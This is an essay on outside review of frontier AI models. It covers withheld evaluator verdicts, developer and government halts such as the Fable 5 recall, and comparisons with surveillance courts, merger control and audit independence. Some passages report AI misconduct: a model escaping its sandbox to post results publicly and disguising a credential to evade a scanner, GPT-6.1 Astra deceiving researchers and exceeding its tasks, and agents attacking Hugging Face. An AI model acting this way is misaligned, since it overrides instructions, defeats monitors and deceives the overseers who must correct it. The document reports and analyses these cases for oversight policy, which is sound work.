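A verdict that stopped a model might be especially unlikely to become public. OpenAI has published contract excerpts that treat an evaluator's findings on a non-public model as confidential. Any version or snapshot counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the time the evaluator wants to publish. If an evaluator persuaded the company to abandon a model, the model would stay non-public, and the evaluator would need written permission to tell anyone.

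The same terms would cover a case like that of Claude Opus 4, in which the developer releases a repaired version but never the snapshot that worried the evaluator. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI says payment never depends on an assessment's results, and nothing suggests that it has used these terms to hide a verdict to stop. But under these terms, such a verdict could remain unknown even if everybody kept to the contract.

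In confidential cases, evaluators may have persuaded developers to delay or drop several models, which would mean outside review is more powerful than it looks. Developers may also have overruled objections that the public never heard about. Companies have some reason to publish cases like Anthropic's, in which an outsider finds a serious fault and the company fixes it, because they reflect fairly well on both. A company that launched the version an evaluator had advised against would have much less reason to print that advice in its system card.

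## Who has stopped an AI system, and by what authority?

Developers made most of the known decisions to halt or delay an AI system, usually because their own tests or their staff's use of the system had revealed a problem. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release, and OpenAI delayed another model at the government's request. Ethics boards have also objected to products, but the best-known boards could only advise.

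### Developers' own decisions

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not offer to the general public. Anthropic explains in the system card that the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because attackers could use this ability as well as defenders, the company gave the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive work. Outside groups, including government organisations, had tested the model for cyber and other risks, and Anthropic used their results in its overall risk assessment. But it attributes the decision to restrict the release to its own testing, so outsiders cannot tell how much the other testers influenced that decision.

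Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction, and the company had concluded that those risks remained low. An outside reviewer who only checked whether Anthropic was following its policy would probably have found no reason to object to a general release. Anthropic had also, for the first time, held a new model back from widespread use by its own staff until it passed a 24-hour internal review.

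OpenAI's halt also began inside the company. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods, which a limited number of staff were using under supervision. The model kept trying at obstacles where earlier models had given up. In one case it got around the limits of its isolated environment to post results on a public website, although OpenAI had told it to post them only on an internal chat service. In another, it disguised a login credential so that a scanner would not block it.

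OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. OpenAI mentions no outside reviewer. The company's existing tests had missed the behaviour, so an outsider running similar tests beforehand would probably have missed it too.

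OpenAI later cancelled a public launch as well. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September the company confirmed that, for safety reasons, it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due in October, and people expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, says that in internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

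After the sycophancy episode of 2025, OpenAI promised to treat deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a launch, and it seems to have kept that promise here. For the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also described a "blocking" evaluation of the model's behaviour before staff could use it. This resembles an ethics board's review in that nothing proceeds without approval, but OpenAI is judging its own model.

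Anthropic announced the most recent delay on 30 November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would postpone the release of its latest model by six weeks and limit employees' use of it in the meantime. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers, automated filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm, were below the standard it wanted for more capable models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei said the delay could grow if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

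By then Anthropic had embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with "employee-like access" to its models. They were in a good position to find faults in the classifiers, but Amodei credited the decision to Anthropic's own judgement and did not connect them to it. He also hoped the delay would encourage other companies to call for a wider halt, which gave him a reason to announce it. A company that quietly spends six more weeks repairing a model has no such reason, so there have probably been more delays of this kind than the public knows.

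Apollo Research advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, but no outsider is known to have given similar advice before any of these four decisions. A developer has advantages over an outsider, because its staff work with a model for weeks before most evaluators see it and its managers can stop a launch without persuading another organisation. But the same managers set the standard, decide whether the model meets it and bear the cost of a delay, so they can lower the standard when waiting becomes too expensive.

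### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. In the weeks before, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had told the US government about the launch several times, and a source close to the company said the government did not object.

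Two days after the launch, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials to report that it had found a way around the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what followed. At least five other companies also called officials. Officials spent hours that Friday trying unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at Anthropic, they gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and would not explain the threat. That evening the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

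People close to the two sides disagree about whether the order was necessary. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking claims that Anthropic dismissed Amazon's report as "not a real issue", while a source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to fix the problem.

The technical evidence was fairly weak. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and had received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions any defender would ask. Anthropic argued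 that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Anthropic then had to satisfy the government before it could bring the models back. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said the company sent engineers to Washington to show it had already solved the problem. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and the National Security Agency (NSA) replied that its changes were inadequate, and Anthropic made more. Various agency heads gradually approved them. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 from 26 June, and the government lifted the controls on both models four days later.

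If the official's account is accurate, CAISI and the NSA delivered a verdict to stop, and it held. The verdict concerned a relaunch rather than a first release, but no outside reviewer of a frontier model is known to have come closer to a legally binding refusal. Before the launch, CAISI had no legal force behind its review, and Anthropic could release the model unless someone persuaded it not to. Under the export controls, the models stayed offline until the government agreed to bring them back.

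Anthropic gives a more flattering account, saying that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a gap that officials want closed. But the official was defending a drastic order, Anthropic was defending its product, and CAISI has not published its findings.

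The repair, an improved classifier, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Whether the repair was worth three weeks without the models depends on how dangerous the technique was, and nobody had an agreed way to measure this. Anthropic has since started drafting a way to measure it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, because other models could do the same work.

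### Executive Order 14409 and the GPT-5.6 request

Ten days before the recall, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which was meant to avoid giving the government a veto over AI releases. An earlier draft would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. Trump cancelled the signing planned for 21 May because he feared the order would reduce America's lead in AI, The Next Web reports. The version he signed on 2 June is voluntary.

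Under the signed order, agencies must develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA director uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models", according to the law firm Crowell's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, chosen jointly with the government. Public release usually comes after the release to partners, so the total delay can be longer than 30 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

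The order also includes a provision that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Read literally, this prevents officials from using that section to demand a licence but leaves intact their powers under other laws, such as export controls. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable and Mythos, it told Anthropic by letter that it no longer needed a licence to export them, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The administration had therefore required a licence for two models on 12 June, ten days after disclaiming licensing in the order.

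On 24 June, as OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the company to release the model to a short list of trusted partners first. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). The request grew out of conversations with two White House offices, those responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

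In public, OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, as a preview for partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Officials have less control if they only receive a list of customers than if they approve each name on it. The preview began on 26 June. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and the company released the model to everyone 13 days later, on 9 July.

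No test result is known to have prompted the request. Officials cited security concerns and were still building the framework the executive order called for. METR had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol but gave no verdict on its release. The government asked for a restricted release as a precaution, and the resulting delay would not appear in any count of reviewers' refusals.

OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them. But Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the limited preview the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", meaning that it expected to reach the public sooner by agreeing than by refusing.

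Anthropic's experience less than two weeks earlier explains why. Officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable, failed to persuade it and issued a binding order the same day. An administration official then told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government. Another person familiar with the matter called this a "de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would not defy the White House. OpenAI could therefore accept a short delay that it helped arrange or risk a longer one outside its control. The federal government is also an important customer for many AI developers, which gives them another reason to stay on good terms with it.

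The White House denied that it had cleared GPT-5.6 for release. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". This accurately describes the executive order, but a company may find it too risky to refuse a request from officials who can respond with a binding order. And because the delay was formally OpenAI's choice, the officials did not have to give written reasons or offer an appeal, as an ethics board or its regulator might.

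Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, warned that reviews at the point of release would also be under a lot of pressure and could easily be rushed. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she suggests assessing the most capable models inside each company at regular intervals instead, perhaps every quarter. This would include unreleased models that a company uses internally, which could leak or be misused by staff. Reviewers would still need some way to make a company act on a bad result.

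The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, gives no one the legal authority to stop an AI system. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". An auditor working under the accord could conclude that a model should not be released, but a company that released it anyway would be breaking a promise rather than a law. The accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start".

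### Ethics boards and company panels

Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an outside ethics board that could advise it but not block a product. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 Axon asked the board about a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers, and the board voted 8 to 4 against it.

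A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a much broader plan than the trial the board had rejected. Nine members, most of the board, resigned in protest. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the project within days of announcing it but did not promise to abandon it. The company later set up a new advisory council.

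The vote did not stop Axon from announcing the drones. Axon paused them only when the dispute was public, and the effect of the resignations is hard to separate from that of the wider criticism. Members could also resign only once, and those who left could no longer vote on the next version of the drone or anything else.

West Midlands Police, in England, followed its ethics committee's advice more closely. The force was leading a government-funded project to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. In 2020 the developers found a coding error, and after they corrected it the model was far less accurate than they had believed. Wired reported that year that the committee had unanimously refused to support continuing the project in its existing form. Development of that version stopped, and the police never used the model in their operations. The committee had no veto,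 but the force had little to lose by agreeing because the model had just failed at its intended task.

Some technology companies have internal panels whose refusals are binding. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google had turned down a financial firm that wanted to use AI to help decide whom to lend money to, after weeks of internal discussion about the risk of discrimination. IBM had rejected a client's request for an advanced facial-recognition system, and Microsoft had restricted software that imitates people's voices. These panels consisted of executives and other senior staff, so their decisions were the company's own. The decisions are further evidence that developers sometimes refuse, but they do not show that a developer would accept a refusal from outside.

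### Lack of will or lack of power

| Who objected | To what | Could they enforce it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axon's ethics board | A police trial of Taser drones | No | Axon announced a broader plan, then paused it |
| West Midlands Police's ethics committee | Continuing with a flawed prediction model | No | Development stopped |
| Two White House offices | An immediate general release of GPT-5.6 | Not under the executive order | OpenAI delayed the general release by 13 days |
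| CAISI and the NSA | Anthropic's first repairs to Fable 5 | Yes, while the export controls lasted | Anthropic made further repairs |
| Google's internal reviewers | An AI project for a lender | Yes | Google declined the work |

The objectors in these cases were willing to refuse but lacked power, so the outcome depended on whether the organisation had its own reasons to listen. West Midlands Police had a broken model, and OpenAI wanted to avoid a worse dispute with the government. Axon's board voted against the company that had appointed it, and most of its members resigned over the issue, but Axon at first thought it had more to gain from the announcement than from listening to its board.

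But these cases are a biased sample, because they became known when somebody objected, and a board that approves everything rarely makes the news. They show that some reviewers will refuse even when they have no veto, but they don't show that most would.

CAISI's two reviews of Fable 5 offer a more direct comparison, because the same agency examined the same model within a month. The government reportedly raised no objection before the launch, when it could only advise. CAISI reportedly rejected Anthropic's first repairs after the export controls made its approval necessary. This is what one would expect if power makes reviewers more willing to refuse. But by then Amazon's report had given CAISI a specific fault to look for and the president had taken a side, so the agency might have objected even without the power to keep the model offline.

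## Does a low refusal rate show that a review is weak?

A low refusal rate does not by itself show that a review is weak, because a strong reviewer and a weak one can refuse almost the same share of the systems they see. Suppose developers plan 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 are unacceptable. If the reviewer is known to be strong, developers abandon 80 of the 100 before submitting them. They repair or withdraw another 15 after hearing objections, and the reviewer refuses 4 and misses 1. A weak reviewer deters nobody, so developers submit all 1,000. It also refuses 4, but it gets nothing repaired and lets 96 unacceptable systems through.

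| | Strong reviewer | Weak reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Systems submitted | 920 | 1,000 |
| Unacceptable systems among them | 20 | 100 |
| Repaired or withdrawn | 15 | 0 |
| Refused | 4 | 4 |
| Missed | 1 | 96 |
| Refusal rate | 0.43% | 0.40% |

If the weak reviewer refused ten systems instead of four, its refusal rate would be more than twice the strong reviewer's, but it would still let 90 unacceptable systems through.

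The example assumes that everyone agrees which systems are unacceptable, that repairs work, that neither reviewer refuses or deters an acceptable system, and that a review counts as completed even if the system is withdrawn. It also assumes that a developer who avoids the review gives up on the system. This last assumption is doubtful for most AI reviews, which are voluntary. If the developers of the 80 deterred systems released them unreviewed, 81 unacceptable systems would reach the public under the strong reviewer, not many fewer than the 96 under the weak one.

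Deterrence, repair and withdrawal can therefore each reduce the number of refusals. Repair and withdrawal can be traced in the reviewer's files because somebody had to object first. Counting every objection at first submission would raise the strong reviewer's rate to 2.1 percent (19 of 920) and leave the weak reviewer's at 0.4 percent. Deterrence doesn't appear in the files. Screening projects before review, as regulatory sandboxes do, has a similar effect, since projects turned away at that stage never become completed reviews.

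An invented example shows only that this is possible. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and the European Commission, in its merger reviews, both have a real veto and very rarely use it. Enough is known about both to see what happened in some of the cases they would otherwise have refused.

### The US surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides in secret whether American agencies may wiretap or search people to gather foreign intelligence. Federal agencies made 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012, and the judges denied 11, or 0.03 percent, according to Clarke's *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*

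The annual statistics that critics usually quote start with the final application, so they leave out most of the discussion between the court and the government. The government sends in a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff analyses it, the judge on duty forms a preliminary view, and the lawyer tells the government that view. The government can then add information, change the request or drop it.

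In 2013 the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told Congress that 24.4 percent of the matters submitted from July to September that year had changed substantively because of the court's questions or actions (Walton, 2013). The government had also withheld some applications, often after hearing that a judge would not approve them. Walton admitted that deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, could be "a judgment call". A change could also mean that the government had supplied more information without reducing the surveillance.

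Since then the courts have also published their own count, which looks quite different from the government's. For 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reports 254 final applications. The court approved all 250 that included electronic surveillance, eight of them with modifications. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which starts from the proposed applications, counts 257. Of these, the court modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. The office explains in its report for 2024 that "denied" includes applications the government dropped after learning that the court would not grant them. The three denials of 2025 are therefore probably the three applications missing from the Justice Department's total.

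Clarke thinks the approval rate is also misleading because the government has little reason to submit a request it expects to lose. Applications take time and effort, and losing embarrasses lawyers who will face the same judges again. After tens of thousands of requests, the government also knows what the court will accept. Approval rates are similar in other American procedures where a judge hears only one side. Courts approved 99.93 percent of 50,419 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 1968 and 2012, and 760 of 763 requests in one year for searches whose targets would learn of them only later.

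Clarke concedes that those judges might be too lenient as well, which weakens the comparison. Criminal wiretaps also get a later check that foreign intelligence surveillance usually does not get, because prosecutors normally use the recordings at a trial, where the defendant can challenge them.

Deterrence is even harder to establish. *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, compiled by the privacy group EPIC, shows that applications to the court fell from 1,485 in 2016 to 363 in 2023. Agencies may have become more careful about what they asked for, but they may also have had fewer suspects or switched to other legal powers, and any of these would reduce the number of applications.

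Critics see the record as evidence that the court is a rubber stamp. According to an article published by the Federal Bar Association (2016), the court modified only 533 of more than 35,000 requests between 1979 and 2013. That is about 1.5 percent, far below Walton's 24.4 percent, mainly because the older figure omits changes made before the final application. The article's better criticism is that the court hears only the government. James Robertson, a former judge of the court, agreed that judges need to hear both sides. KBIA (2013), a public radio station in Missouri, noted that the court's staff might meet government lawyers two or three times a week, so one could accuse the court of working "hand in glove" with them.

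The critics' strongest evidence is that the court authorised two mass surveillance programmes of the National Security Agency. Chin recalls these approvals, which Edward Snowden later revealed, in *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*. Someone who thinks the programmes were unlawful will not be reassured that judges changed a quarter of the routine applications. A judge can read every file closely and still share the government's mistaken view of the law, especially if nobody is there to argue against it. The courts must now usually appoint an outside adviser when an application raises a new or significant legal question. They made seven such appointments in 2024, when the court received 352 applications.

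MLex (2026) reports that a former chief judge was still denying in March 2026 that the court was a rubber stamp. The courts' figures partly support the denial, because judges evidently read the applications and challenge some of them, but the figures don't show whether judges challenge the right ones.

### European merger control

Large companies that want to merge in the European Union must notify the European Commission, which can prohibit the deal if it would harm competition. The Commission has 25 working days to clear the merger, with or without conditions, or to open an in-depth investigation lasting up to 90 more working days. The conditions, called remedies or commitments, often require the companies to sell some subsidiaries.

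Between September 1990 and May 2025, companies notified the European Commission of 9,647 mergers, and the Commission prohibited 33 of them, or 0.3 percent (European Commission, 2025). It cleared another 512 subject to commitments, and companies withdrew 257. For every prohibition, there were about 15 conditional clearances and eight withdrawals.

Not all of the withdrawals amounted to refusals. Clougherty, Duso and Seldeslachts (2016), in *Deterrence in EU merger policy*, point out that companies may withdraw during the first phase for internal reasons, but that commentators often treat withdrawals from an in-depth investigation as "virtual prohibitions". There were 56 withdrawals from in-depth investigations. According to JD Supra, two deals from 2022, including the building materials company Kingspan's planned purchase of Trimo, ended because a prohibition was looming. The European Commission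 later fined Kingspan €40 million for giving incorrect and misleading information during the review, so even a reviewer with a veto can't be sure of getting honest answers.

The refusal rate depends heavily on which of these cases one counts:

| What is counted | Cases | Refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance court, 2025: final applications for electronic surveillance | 250 | 0 | 0% |
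| Surveillance court, 2025: proposed applications | 257 | 3 | 1.2% |
| The same, including partial denials | 257 | 18 | 7.0% |
| EU mergers, 1990–2025: all notifications | 9,647 | 33 | 0.3% |
| EU mergers, 1990–2025: in-depth investigations | 304 | 33 | 10.9% |
| The same, including withdrawals at that stage | 304 | 89 | 29.3% |

Counts can differ even for a single year. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) counts five withdrawals among the 384 mergers notified in 2025. Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report* reports none, apparently because it covers only in-depth investigations.

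Most notified mergers probably deserved approval. About 85 percent of those notified in 2025 went through a simplified procedure for cases unlikely to cause trouble, which is one reason the overall refusal rate is so low.

The evidence of deterrence is also better for merger control than for the surveillance court. VoxEU's *Competition policy at work* describes a survey of British lawyers which found that for every merger the authorities blocked or modified, companies abandoned or altered about five others. A Dutch survey put the figure at 7.5. In the invented example, the strong reviewer deters 80 systems and stops or changes 19, a ratio of about four to one, which is not high by the standards of merger control. But the survey figures are lawyers' estimates of deals that mostly never became public.

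Studies of whether merger decisions reduce later notifications have had mixed results. *Settle for Now but Block for Tomorrow* (Seldeslachts, Clougherty and Barros, 2009) used data from 28 jurisdictions between 1992 and 2005. It found that one extra prohibition in a typical jurisdiction was followed by 34 fewer merger notifications the next year, while negotiated remedies had no such effect. In a study of more than 4,200 EU mergers from 1990 to 2009, Clougherty and colleagues found that only remedies agreed in the first phase of review deterred later mergers. Prohibitions may have been too rare to have a measurable effect.

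Clougherty and colleagues attribute the difference to bargaining power. Companies dislike delay, so they may offer substantial remedies early to avoid an in-depth investigation. Once it begins, the Commission can threaten them only with a prohibition, and if they don't believe the threat, they can offer less. If this explanation is right, a very low refusal rate helps make a review weak, because companies that doubt the threat offer less thorough remedies.

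A low refusal rate can reflect a regulator's reluctance to refuse. The Commission prohibited five mergers in 2001 and only two in the following nine years. It had become reluctant to use the power after EU courts found problems with its economic analysis in four prohibition cases. Some of the earlier refusals may have been wrong, so the fall could partly reflect a sensible correction, but it is unlikely that companies suddenly started proposing better mergers. Politics can have a similar effect. A&O Shearman, another law firm, found that the number of deals blocked or abandoned over competition concerns in the jurisdictions it surveys fell by more than half in 2025, to 16, while conditional approvals rose sharply, and it counts politics among the causes.

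Critics of EU merger control have evidence of what happened after approval, which critics of the surveillance court mostly lack. Clougherty and colleagues cite an estimate that about a quarter of the mergers approved between 1990 and 2002 were anti-competitive. More recently, Alfano, Carnehl and Stahl (2026), in *A Sufficient Statistics Approach to Merger Evaluation*, compared the revenue of the merged companies in 152 approved mergers with that of similar companies that had not merged. In their model, a relative fall in revenue means that customers are spending elsewhere because the merger left them worse off.

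About 20 percent of the mergers significantly harmed consumers by this measure, including six of the 15 that had an in-depth investigation. Those 15 were the riskiest cases to begin with, and the sample leaves out mergers reviewed under the simplified procedure, so the share among all approved mergers is probably lower. A company's revenue can also fall for reasons unrelated to its merger. Even so, six out of 15 is a poor result for the cases the Commission studied most carefully, and it can't be inferred from the refusal rate.

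### Evidence that would tell a strong reviewer from a weak one

The most direct test is to submit something bad on purpose, as American investigators did when they sent a fictitious study to three ethics boards. If ten more unacceptable systems were added to the example, the strong reviewer would be expected to catch nine or ten and the weak reviewer at most one. To test auditing methods, AI researchers have trained models with hidden faults and asked colleagues to find them. But nobody is publicly known to have tested an outside evaluator this way during a real pre-release review. Such a test would be awkward to arrange because the developer would have to build the faulty model and keep the fault secret. It would also measure only whether the evaluator notices the fault, unless the evaluator were asked for a verdict too.

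The two reviewers would differ just as clearly in how often harm followed approval. About 0.1 percent of the systems the strong reviewer approved would be unacceptable, compared with 9.6 percent for the weak reviewer. In September 2026, the Commission published another study of approved mergers, this one on their effects on innovation and markups.

For AI, this evidence is incomplete. After faults were found in OpenAI's GPT-4o update and Anthropic's Fable 5, the public learned roughly what testing had come before. But most reviews are confidential, so outsiders usually can't connect a later incident with what an evaluator saw or missed. Waiting for harm is also a bad way to judge reviews that are meant to prevent catastrophes, because a reviewer could miss a serious danger in several models and still have a perfect record until something terrible happened.

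Nobody publishes a count of AI systems that developers changed or withdrew after a reviewer's adverse comments. Secrecy doesn't justify this omission. The surveillance court handles some of the most sensitive files in the United States, and a 2015 law requires its administrators to publish such a count every year. A government institute could likewise report, without naming any models, how many it had tested, how often it had advised against release, and how often the developer then changed or dropped the model. It would also need to record the developer's reasons, because a developer may drop a model for being too expensive to run.

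Published disagreement is the kind of evidence AI reviews supply best. Apollo Research's advice on an early version of Claude Opus 4 and METR's criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports show that these evaluators can object. These examples don't show how often evaluators object, because developers often control what gets published.

Finally, someone can check whether developers met the conditions. This matters most when a reviewer defends a low refusal rate by pointing to repairs. In merger control, research cited by Clougherty and colleagues found that remedies only partly restored competition, and that those agreed in the first phase tended to work better. For AI, the checks are patchy. American officials reportedly checked Anthropic's repairs to Fable 5 before they let the model return. But nobody outside OpenAI's own programme is known to have retested the final safeguards of GPT-5.5, and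 the Norwegian sandbox did not have to report whether companies had followed its advice.

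## Can a reviewer who depends on the developer give a bad verdict?

Evaluators who depend on a developer can criticise it, and some have done so in public. Apollo Research advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, and METR found that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. But both could do this only because Anthropic had given them access. An evaluator may depend on a developer for money, access to its models and staff, and permission to publish. By late 2026 some leading evaluators were refusing developers' money, but developers still decided what evaluators could see, and they could remove evidence from the evaluators' reports.

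### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how dependence affects reviewers comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants had to choose and pay outside auditors to measure their pollution, so an auditor who reported a breach risked losing a customer. In a field experiment published in 2013, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly selected some of the plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors' reports became more truthful, and the plants reduced their pollution.

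Plants got the new arrangement at random, so the result can't be explained by dirtier plants picking more lenient auditors. But the economists changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing the source of the auditors' pay, and how much from assigning auditors at random or from the auditors knowing their work might be checked.

The basic incentive is the same in AI, since a developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can invite someone else next time, whether it paid the full fee or nothing. The repeated measurements are much harder to copy. A second auditor can take another reading from a chimney and compare it with a legal limit, but there is usually no such limit for an AI model, and two evaluators who agree on everything a model did may still disagree about how dangerous it is. Gujarat also had a regulator that received the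 audits and could punish the plants. A truthful report about an AI model often goes only to its developer and the public, so it may change the developer's behaviour less than truthful audits changed the plants' behaviour in Gujarat.

A close relationship with the developer, as well as money, may make a reviewer lenient. Scholars of regulation call the closeness between regulators and an industry "relational distance", and they have found that regulators punish an industry less when they are closer to it. That may be a sign of capture, but regulators who know a company well could also be getting it to fix problems without punishing it. The finding is therefore weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. It also concerns officials who can impose penalties, which AI evaluators cannot.

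Evaluators have close ties to developers. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the independence standard that the law sets for accountants. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on testing the training that OpenAI uses to prevent scheming, and is now assessing whether OpenAI's training encourages models to undermine their controls. The earlier work gives Apollo useful knowledge, but it may also make it harder for Apollo to conclude that the whole approach has failed.

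### Who pays and who chooses

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did provide free tokens, the units in which developers charge for using a model, and METR used most of them to analyse data. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, describes similar terms for a six-week pilot at OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Neither the lab nor its staff accept payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary place to work. This kind of help is unlikely to lead to a favourable report, because the evaluators use it up doing the work.

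OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered all its outside assessors direct payment, free use of its models, or both, and that some declined. It forbids tying payment to results, which prevents the crudest kind of influence, but an evaluator may still hope to be hired again.

Some evaluators have therefore adopted part of the Gujarat arrangement. They don't take the developer's money, but the developer still chooses them. OpenAI picked the four organisations in its first round of embedded assessments, and it must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part. It can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible when outsiders will read a company's most sensitive files. But if plants in Gujarat had been able to reject individual auditors, they could easily have got around the random assignment.

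Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is the least clearly independent of the four. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is true, Goodfire has shown that it can refuse OpenAI something valuable, but it also has more at stake in the relationship than an ordinary auditor because it might become a takeover target again.

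### Promises of employee-like access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and training. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September, after details were disclosed about an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

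Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, many of them evaluators, signed an open letter on what such access should involve. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Transluce's chief executive. They set five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. AI companies should not own them, give them other significant business or make any reward depend on their findings.
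- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms. They should be able to speak freely to the company's board, and any redactions should have a time limit and protect only critical interests such as security and customers' data.
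- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should be confident that their funding would survive such conclusions.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

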